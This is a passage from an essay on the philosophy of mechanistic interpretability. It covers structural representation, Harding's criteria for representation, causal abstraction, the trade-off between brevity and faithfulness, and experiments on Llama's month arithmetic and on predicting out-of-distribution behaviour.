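An architecture can make a relation easier or harder to use. Mallory observes in *Formats of representation in large language models* that attention heads compare activations directly, which makes the distances between them available to the rest of the network. Older recurrent networks compress everything into one state and have no operation that compares the activations for different words. These differences affect what a network could use, but it takes an experiment to show that a trained head uses a particular relation.

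Mallory had defined structural representation in terms of partial isomorphism, but gave this up in response to Maley's *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* (2026). Maley's example is a thermometer whose column moves in steps of one centimetre. It has 101 possible heights for infinitely many temperatures, so there is no isomorphism between the two. A homomorphism can map a range of temperatures to each height, and the size of that range is the thermometer's resolution.

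Maley requires a "natural" relation, meaning the ordinary order of larger and smaller magnitudes. This requirement is meant to exclude relations invented to fit, as in Newman's objection. It works for thermometers but would be a poor rule for networks. The representation with steps of 150° scrambles the order of the numbers but still allows perfect addition. If a network used it, the relation that mattered would be the one its later layers relied on, even if that relation looked unnatural to us.

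Maley and Mallory still disagree about whether structural representation is anything more than analog representation, as in a thermometer. Maley thinks it isn't. Mallory replies that a medium may vary in many ways that no operation uses, and that adding dimensions doesn't change this. The month circle illustrates Mallory's point well, because Llama places August on a circle at the start of the computation but does not add by moving around it.

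### Information, use and misrepresentation

To turn such requirements into experiments on language models, Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if

- it carries information about the property;
- the system uses that information to perform its task; and
- it could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

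Researchers can use a probe to test whether activations carry information about a property. To test whether the network uses that information, Harding suggests removing it and seeing whether the network does worse. Nobody knows how later layers read the information, so the intervention has to work against every probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers, while leaving information about other properties intact. Harding leaves open which probes are plausible, so the old dispute about how complex a probe may be applies here too.

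The month circle in Llama's early activations clearly meets the first criterion. Feucht and colleagues give reason to doubt that it meets the second for adding months, though the model may use the circle for something else. A claim that activations represent something should therefore specify the task.

Harding includes misrepresentation because researchers want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. Suppose a model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, possibly because it represented "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if an internal state can stand for "verb" even when the word is a noun. So, as with wrong scientific models, we have to allow a map that only usually holds and treat the exceptions as mistakes.

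*Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts similar conditions for information and use but none for misrepresentation, on the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything without something else, such as how the rest of the system processes the state.

Llama's mistakes with months support both sides. The model gets "twenty months after October" wrong, where the sum is 10 + 20 = 30. But when Feucht and colleagues copied activations from questions it had answered wrongly into addition problems, the model gave the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases it had represented the sum correctly and gone wrong later, when converting it to a month. A misrepresented sum therefore doesn't explain those mistakes, but the researchers could rule it out only because they knew what a wrong sum would look like.

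## What turns a preserved structure into an explanation

A copy of a network preserves every relation in it, so the map from the original to the copy is an isomorphism. A copy of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has the same weights, responds to every intervention as the original does, and gives the same wrong answer when asked which month comes twenty months after October. But the copy doesn't help anyone understand the mistake, because we could already run the same experiments on the original.

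So preserving more relations doesn't always explain more. The copy passes three of the four tests of informativeness: we fixed the relations beforehand, it preserves every distinction, and the weights determine which units correspond. It fails only the test requiring new conclusions that could turn out to be false, because its predictions can be wrong only if someone made a mistake in copying.

Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers know every weight in a neural network, can measure every activation exactly and can repeat any experiment perfectly, yet still don't understand the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the researchers' position to that of a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will.

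### Brevity against faithfulness

An explanation has to leave things out, which usually makes it less accurate. For example, a network might take ten switches as input, which have 1,024 possible settings. It answers "yes" when switch 1 is on or when switches 2, 3 and 4 are all on, except that it answers "no" when all ten are on. The table below gives five accounts of this network. An account's length is the number of times it mentions a switch, and the last two columns add a penalty to that length for each wrong prediction.

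| Account of the network | Mentions | Wrong predictions | Total, penalty of 1 | Total, penalty of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0 | 449 | 449 | 8,980 |
| "Yes" if switch 1 is on | 1 | 65 | 66 | 1,301 |
| "Yes" if 1 is on, or if 2, 3 and 4 are | 4 | 1 | 5 | 24 |
| The same, but "no" if all ten are on | 14 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| A list of all 1,024 settings and answers | 10,240 | 0 | 10,240 | 10,240 |

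Three extra mentions get rid of 64 mistakes, and the next ten get rid of only one. Whether that last mistake is worth ten mentions depends on what it would cost us. If all ten switches are on only when a building is on fire, we should probably pay. The full list never wins, because a much shorter account is just as accurate. (We could count wrong predictions about interventions in the same way.)

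Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise hold that the right level of precision depends on the goal. Someone who has to guarantee that a critical system is safe needs more precision than someone who wants to steer a model roughly. They adopt Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that we can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that we also have to choose how to measure precision. That choice matters, as small changes in the method of measurement greatly changed the score of the circuit for indirect objects.

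But a short and accurate account can still be useless. A zip file is shorter than the original and loses no information, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi doubt that it generally gives us more understanding. They count a compression as an explanation only if it helps people understand. That is reasonable, but we still have to say what understanding is.

### What would have happened otherwise

On Woodward's account, we explain an outcome by identifying what made a difference to it, which lets us say what would have happened if things had been different. Suppose a network that compares pairs of shapes answers "no" to two circles followed by a star and a moon. According to the three-step equality algorithm, it answers "no" because the first pair matches and the second doesn't. This implies that the answer would have been "yes" if the second pair had been two stars, or if we had made the network treat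 the star and the moon as equal.

We could also answer these questions with the copy, but only by running it again for each one. The copy also has no variable for "the second pair matches", so to make that true or false, we would first have to find out which activations to change. Causal abstraction adds variables we understand, a way to set each one, and a guarantee that the network will then do what the algorithm predicts.

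Philosophers disagree about how practical such an intervention has to be. Geiger, Harding and Icard contrast Woodward, who requires only that an intervention be possible in principle, with the statistician Paul Holland's slogan "no causation without manipulation", which they take to mean manipulation that people can carry out in practice. When the map is a rotation, a researcher can easily calculate the required change, so the difference matters mainly for the unrestricted maps that let any algorithm fit.

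### Cases that nobody has tried

If we want to explain only one fixed behaviour, with every input and output specified, Geiger, Harding and Icard find it hard to see what anyone could demand beyond causal abstraction. But they think researchers are rarely in this position, because we see only a small sample of what a system does, and a "task" usually includes many cases that nobody has listed or even clearly defined.

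Their example is a child who sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces and can tell whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. We might explain this with the three-step algorithm. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should then expect success with shapes and arrows, because the child only has to apply the same comparison to the arrows. If the child fails, we would conclude that the state we had labelled "same" represented at most sameness among faces.

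The small network that Geiger, Harding and Icard built by hand would fail a test like this, because the three-step algorithm fits it on inputs of 0 and 1 but not on some larger inputs. An explanation can therefore be right about a fixed set of inputs and wrong about inputs outside it.

This gives them a reason to care which map we use. If a map reads the algorithm's variables from activations in a way that doesn't match how the network works, we have no reason to expect it to give the right values on a new input. They suggest this may justify preferring linear maps for language models, though the right restriction may differ for brains.

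The argument from new cases doesn't rule out the copy, which predicts every new case perfectly, so we need an account that is short as well as general. Geiger, Harding and Icard think the two tend to go together, because people describe tasks with short, general algorithms, and a system that has to learn from limited examples may well arrive at similar ones. They cite evidence that some networks begin to generalise when an algorithm replaces memorised answers. But networks don't always learn the short algorithm that people would guess. For example, Llama places the months on a circle, yet it adds six months to August by calculating 6 + 8.

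### Predicting which answers are wrong

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether knowing a model's internal variables helps to predict its success on unfamiliar prompts. In one of their tasks, Llama 3 8B has to pick out the name that occurs only once in a sentence. The algorithm's main variable is the position of that name, first or second. The researchers' main method works as follows:

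1. Use distributed alignment search on familiar prompts to find where the model stores the position.
2. Run the model on an unfamiliar prompt, such as one with Chinese names, and record the stored position.
3. Copy it into runs on several familiar prompts that the model answered correctly.
4. Check how often the model now gives the name whose position matches its answer to the unfamiliar prompt. The more often it does, the more likely that answer is to be right.

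If the copied value works as the algorithm says it should, the model is probably still using the algorithm.

Huang and colleagues compared this with two kinds of method that don't require knowing the algorithm. One uses the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its own words. The other trains a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt to tell right answers from wrong ones. Each score in the table is the chance that a method rates a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. For confidence, each row shows the best of four versions, which favors that method.

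| Task and change to the prompt | Model's accuracy, before → after | Confidence | Probe | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price in range? New currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Is a price in range? Typos | 96% → 80% | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Unrepeated name: names in another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Unrepeated name: new wording | 98% → 71% | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
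| Factual recall: another language | 90% → 86% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Factual recall: new worked examples | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice: new option symbols | 65% → 60% | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Multiple choice: added distraction | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction: longer prompts | 97% → 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Following an instruction: new wording | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

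Swaps did best in eight of the ten settings and averaged 0.86, compared with 0.72 for the best single version of confidence and 0.71 for the probe. Their advantage came from the unfamiliar prompts. On familiar ones, the probe beat swaps on three of the five tasks. When the currency format changed on the price task, the probe fell from 0.96 to 0.63, while swaps fell only from 0.91 to 0.86.

Comparing two probes gives cleaner evidence that the location matters than comparing a swap with a probe, because swaps and probes differ in several ways. When Huang and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the activations where they had located the algorithm's variable, its average score on unfamiliar prompts rose from 0.71 to 0.78.

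These results support the view that causal variables help predict new cases, but they fall short of the example with the child, where the explanation predicts what will happen before anyone tries. Huang and colleagues first run the model on the new prompt, then judge its answer. They also needed very little understanding of the multiple-choice questions, which range from law to algebra. Their algorithm for them covers little more than the format.

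High interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) did not guarantee good predictions either. Some locations in early layers had high IIA but poorly predicted whether the model would answer correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes the variables at these locations easily, whether or not it then answers correctly.

Forecasting a model's behaviour seems to be harder. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a transcript of a model doing something unexpected, and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools for reading the model's activations, but they did no better than agents that saw only the transcript. The tools usually reported both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never that the feature caused the behaviour. None of the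 three looks for an algorithm's variables by intervening, so this result doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues. It does suggest that a list of what a network represents adds little to the transcript if it leaves out how those things depend on each other.

But interventions aren't always necessary for prediction. Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, studied small transformers that judge whether parentheses balance, and could predict how they would treat unfamiliar inputs just by observing their attention patterns. A good predictor also doesn't have to explain anything. Confidence was the best predictor on the longer instructions, with a score of 0.93, but we can't learn from it how the model follows them. Prediction is a good test of an explanation we already have, but explanation must involve more than prediction.

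### Whether networks contain explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a stronger claim, that trained networks already contain explanations of their own behaviour, and that researchers can extract them. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are

- model-level, or about the network itself rather than a larger system that uses it;
- ontic, or about things that really exist, rather than useful fictions;
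- causal-mechanistic, or a step-by-step account of causes from input to output, with no gaps; and
- falsifiable.

This excludes accounts that mention only a component's purpose, or only a correlation. It doesn't exclude the copy, which is about the network itself, contains only real components, leaves no gaps, and could turn out to contain a copying error. To exclude the copy, Ayonrinde and Jaburi also need their compression requirement. That requirement makes the ontic condition harder to meet, because most short accounts simplify. Even the four-mention account of the ten switches is wrong about one setting.

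They call the explanation inside a network its "ur-explanation", meaning the ideal explanation of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. An explanation that researchers write down is explanatorily faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation layer by layer, not just in its outputs. But a three-step algorithm has no activations of its own, so somebody has to translate between its steps and the network's layers. Only something like the copy matches without translation, but almost every algorithm for the task matches if we allow any translation at all. The definition doesn't specify which translations to allow, so the problem of choosing a map remains.

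They argue, roughly, that there is something to extract because a network that generalises must have picked up regularities in its training data. Regularities make compression possible, so a shorter account of the network should exist. They accept that some networks have memorised answers or use a collection of unreliable rules. Their argument is a good reason to look for short accounts, but it doesn't show that there is only one, or that people could understand it.

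*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found 85 valid circuits in one tiny network. The paper cites psychological research on people's preference for a single coherent explanation, and contrasts it with explanatory pluralism, the view that several explanations can coexist because they serve different purposes or simplify in different ways. Pluralism can't fully account for the 85 circuits, because they all serve the same purpose and simplify in the same way.

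Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing a network into parts by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, instead of by how well it mirrors the network's "real" structure. They reject the idea of one true division. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals, and none of these levels is the only real one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are closer to this view than their talk of extraction suggests, since they also say the best explanation depends on people's concepts and aims.

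The facts about what happens when we intervene on a network don't depend on our aims. An explanation selects and describes some of those facts, and it can get them wrong. This possibility of error is enough to answer the charge that interpretability researchers merely tell plausible stories, even if the network contains no finished explanation.

### Relevance, role and organisation

Some of these facts are much easier to establish than others. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates three claims that researchers often treat as one: that a component affects the behaviour, that it performs a particular operation, and that the components depend on one another in a particular way.

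We need a separate experiment for each question about the four-component network that we used for partial structures. Changing C altered the output component D, so C is relevant. But C might combine A with B or just pass on A, and we can find out which by changing B and watching C. Even when we know what C does, A might also affect D directly. To test that, we have to hold C fixed while we change A and see whether D changes.

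Hu and colleagues take their warnings from neuroscience. Temporarily silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch disrupts the bird's singing at once, but after permanent damage to the same region, the bird recovers. The sudden silencing upsets downstream regions, so its effect doesn't show what the silenced region normally does. Language models also adjust to damage, as GPT-2 small did when other heads took over from its name movers.

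In mice, activity on both sides of one brain area predicts which movement the animal is about to make. Each side might maintain this activity alone, the two might back each other up, or each might need the other. After experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the right pattern, but after they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. The first result alone would not have shown whether the silenced side recovered by itself or with help from the other. From the two together, Hu and colleagues conclude that either side can maintain the activity and restore it in the other.

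A drop in performance after ablating a component is a reason to include that component in the simpler structure, but it doesn't show which step of the algorithm the component should map to, or whether the arrows between steps are right. To test these, Hu and colleagues recommend predicting which intermediate quantities should change and when, and which should stay the same.

They also ask researchers to reconsider their choice of parts. In some language models, the algorithm stays much the same during training while the components that carry it out change. An explanation in terms of the algorithm would therefore outlast one in terms of particular attention heads, which would soon be out of date.

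### When any inference will do

Explanation also becomes too easy if all we require is that people can use one thing to draw conclusions about another. Kieval's *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* raises this worry about networks that scientists use as models of the world, for example to predict the weather. Scientists often accept such a network's output as a conclusion about the weather without treating particular parts of the network as standing for particular parts of the atmosphere. Kieval thinks this leaves inferentialists such as Suárez with two unattractive options. They can deny that these networks represent anything, or they can accept that any inference from one thing to another is enough for representation, which risks making the idea trivial.

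The same worry applies to explanations of networks. On Suárez's account, a copy of Llama could well represent Llama, because we can use the copy to draw as many specific conclusions about Llama as we like. That is acceptable if we are asking only what the copy is about, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the copy explains Llama's behaviour.

The copy lacks something close to what Kieval, following Kareem Khalifa and co-authors, calls "characterization", an interpretation of the model's parts in light of what we know about the target. The steps of the equality algorithm have such an interpretation, but the copy's weights don't. Even a readable interpretation can be wrong, though. A researcher could label a parasite feature "carry the one" and so describe something that Llama doesn't do.

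Kieval proposes building background knowledge into a network's architecture. AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has constraints that push its estimates of the distances between amino acids toward obeying the triangle inequality (no side of a triangle is longer than the other two together). Such constraints give scientists some reason to trust what the network has learned, even if they can't interpret its parts. Limiting alignment maps can help in a similar way, if researchers have a reason for the limit that doesn't depend on the result they want.

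Kieval adds that interpretability methods explain the network, but not necessarily what the network models. Hu and colleagues similarly argue that if a network trained on scientific data uses some mechanism, that mechanism is a hypothesis about the world, and scientists still need independent evidence for it.

### Disagreements about words and about networks

Some of these disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the result of every experiment, which suggests that they are about words. For example, the copy "explains" Llama if an explanation is a complete account of causes, but not if an explanation has to produce understanding. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about whether a causal explanation has to describe a mechanism, which depends largely on how broadly we define "mechanism".

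The circuit that never compares its last two inputs is a mixed case. Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to say that it implements the three-step algorithm, but by the standards of Hu and colleagues, the algorithm misdescribes how the circuit is organised. Both sides can accept the same wiring diagram, so they differ over what "implement" should mean. But the choice of definition doesn't affect whether the algorithm correctly predicts what the circuit will do with new kinds of input.

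Whether a network has one correct explanation is also partly a question about words. A description of its attention heads and a description of its algorithm can both be right, just as a biologist can describe both a heart and its cells. But if two circuits predict different results for the same ablation, at least one is wrong, even if they serve different purposes.

Other disagreements are entirely factual. Researchers can measure how often observation alone predicts new behaviour, and how much interventions add. Whether people could understand what advanced networks do is also a factual question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry that networks may rely on "alien concepts" that nobody could translate into human terms. They conjecture that most of what matters for a network's behaviour is understandable, and say that interpretability research can't succeed otherwise, but they leave the arguments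 for and against the conjecture to others. Networks that add by rotation are an encouraging case, because the method looks strange to anyone who learned to add by carrying digits, yet mathematicians already had a theory of it. However, those networks were tiny, and people already fully understood their task.
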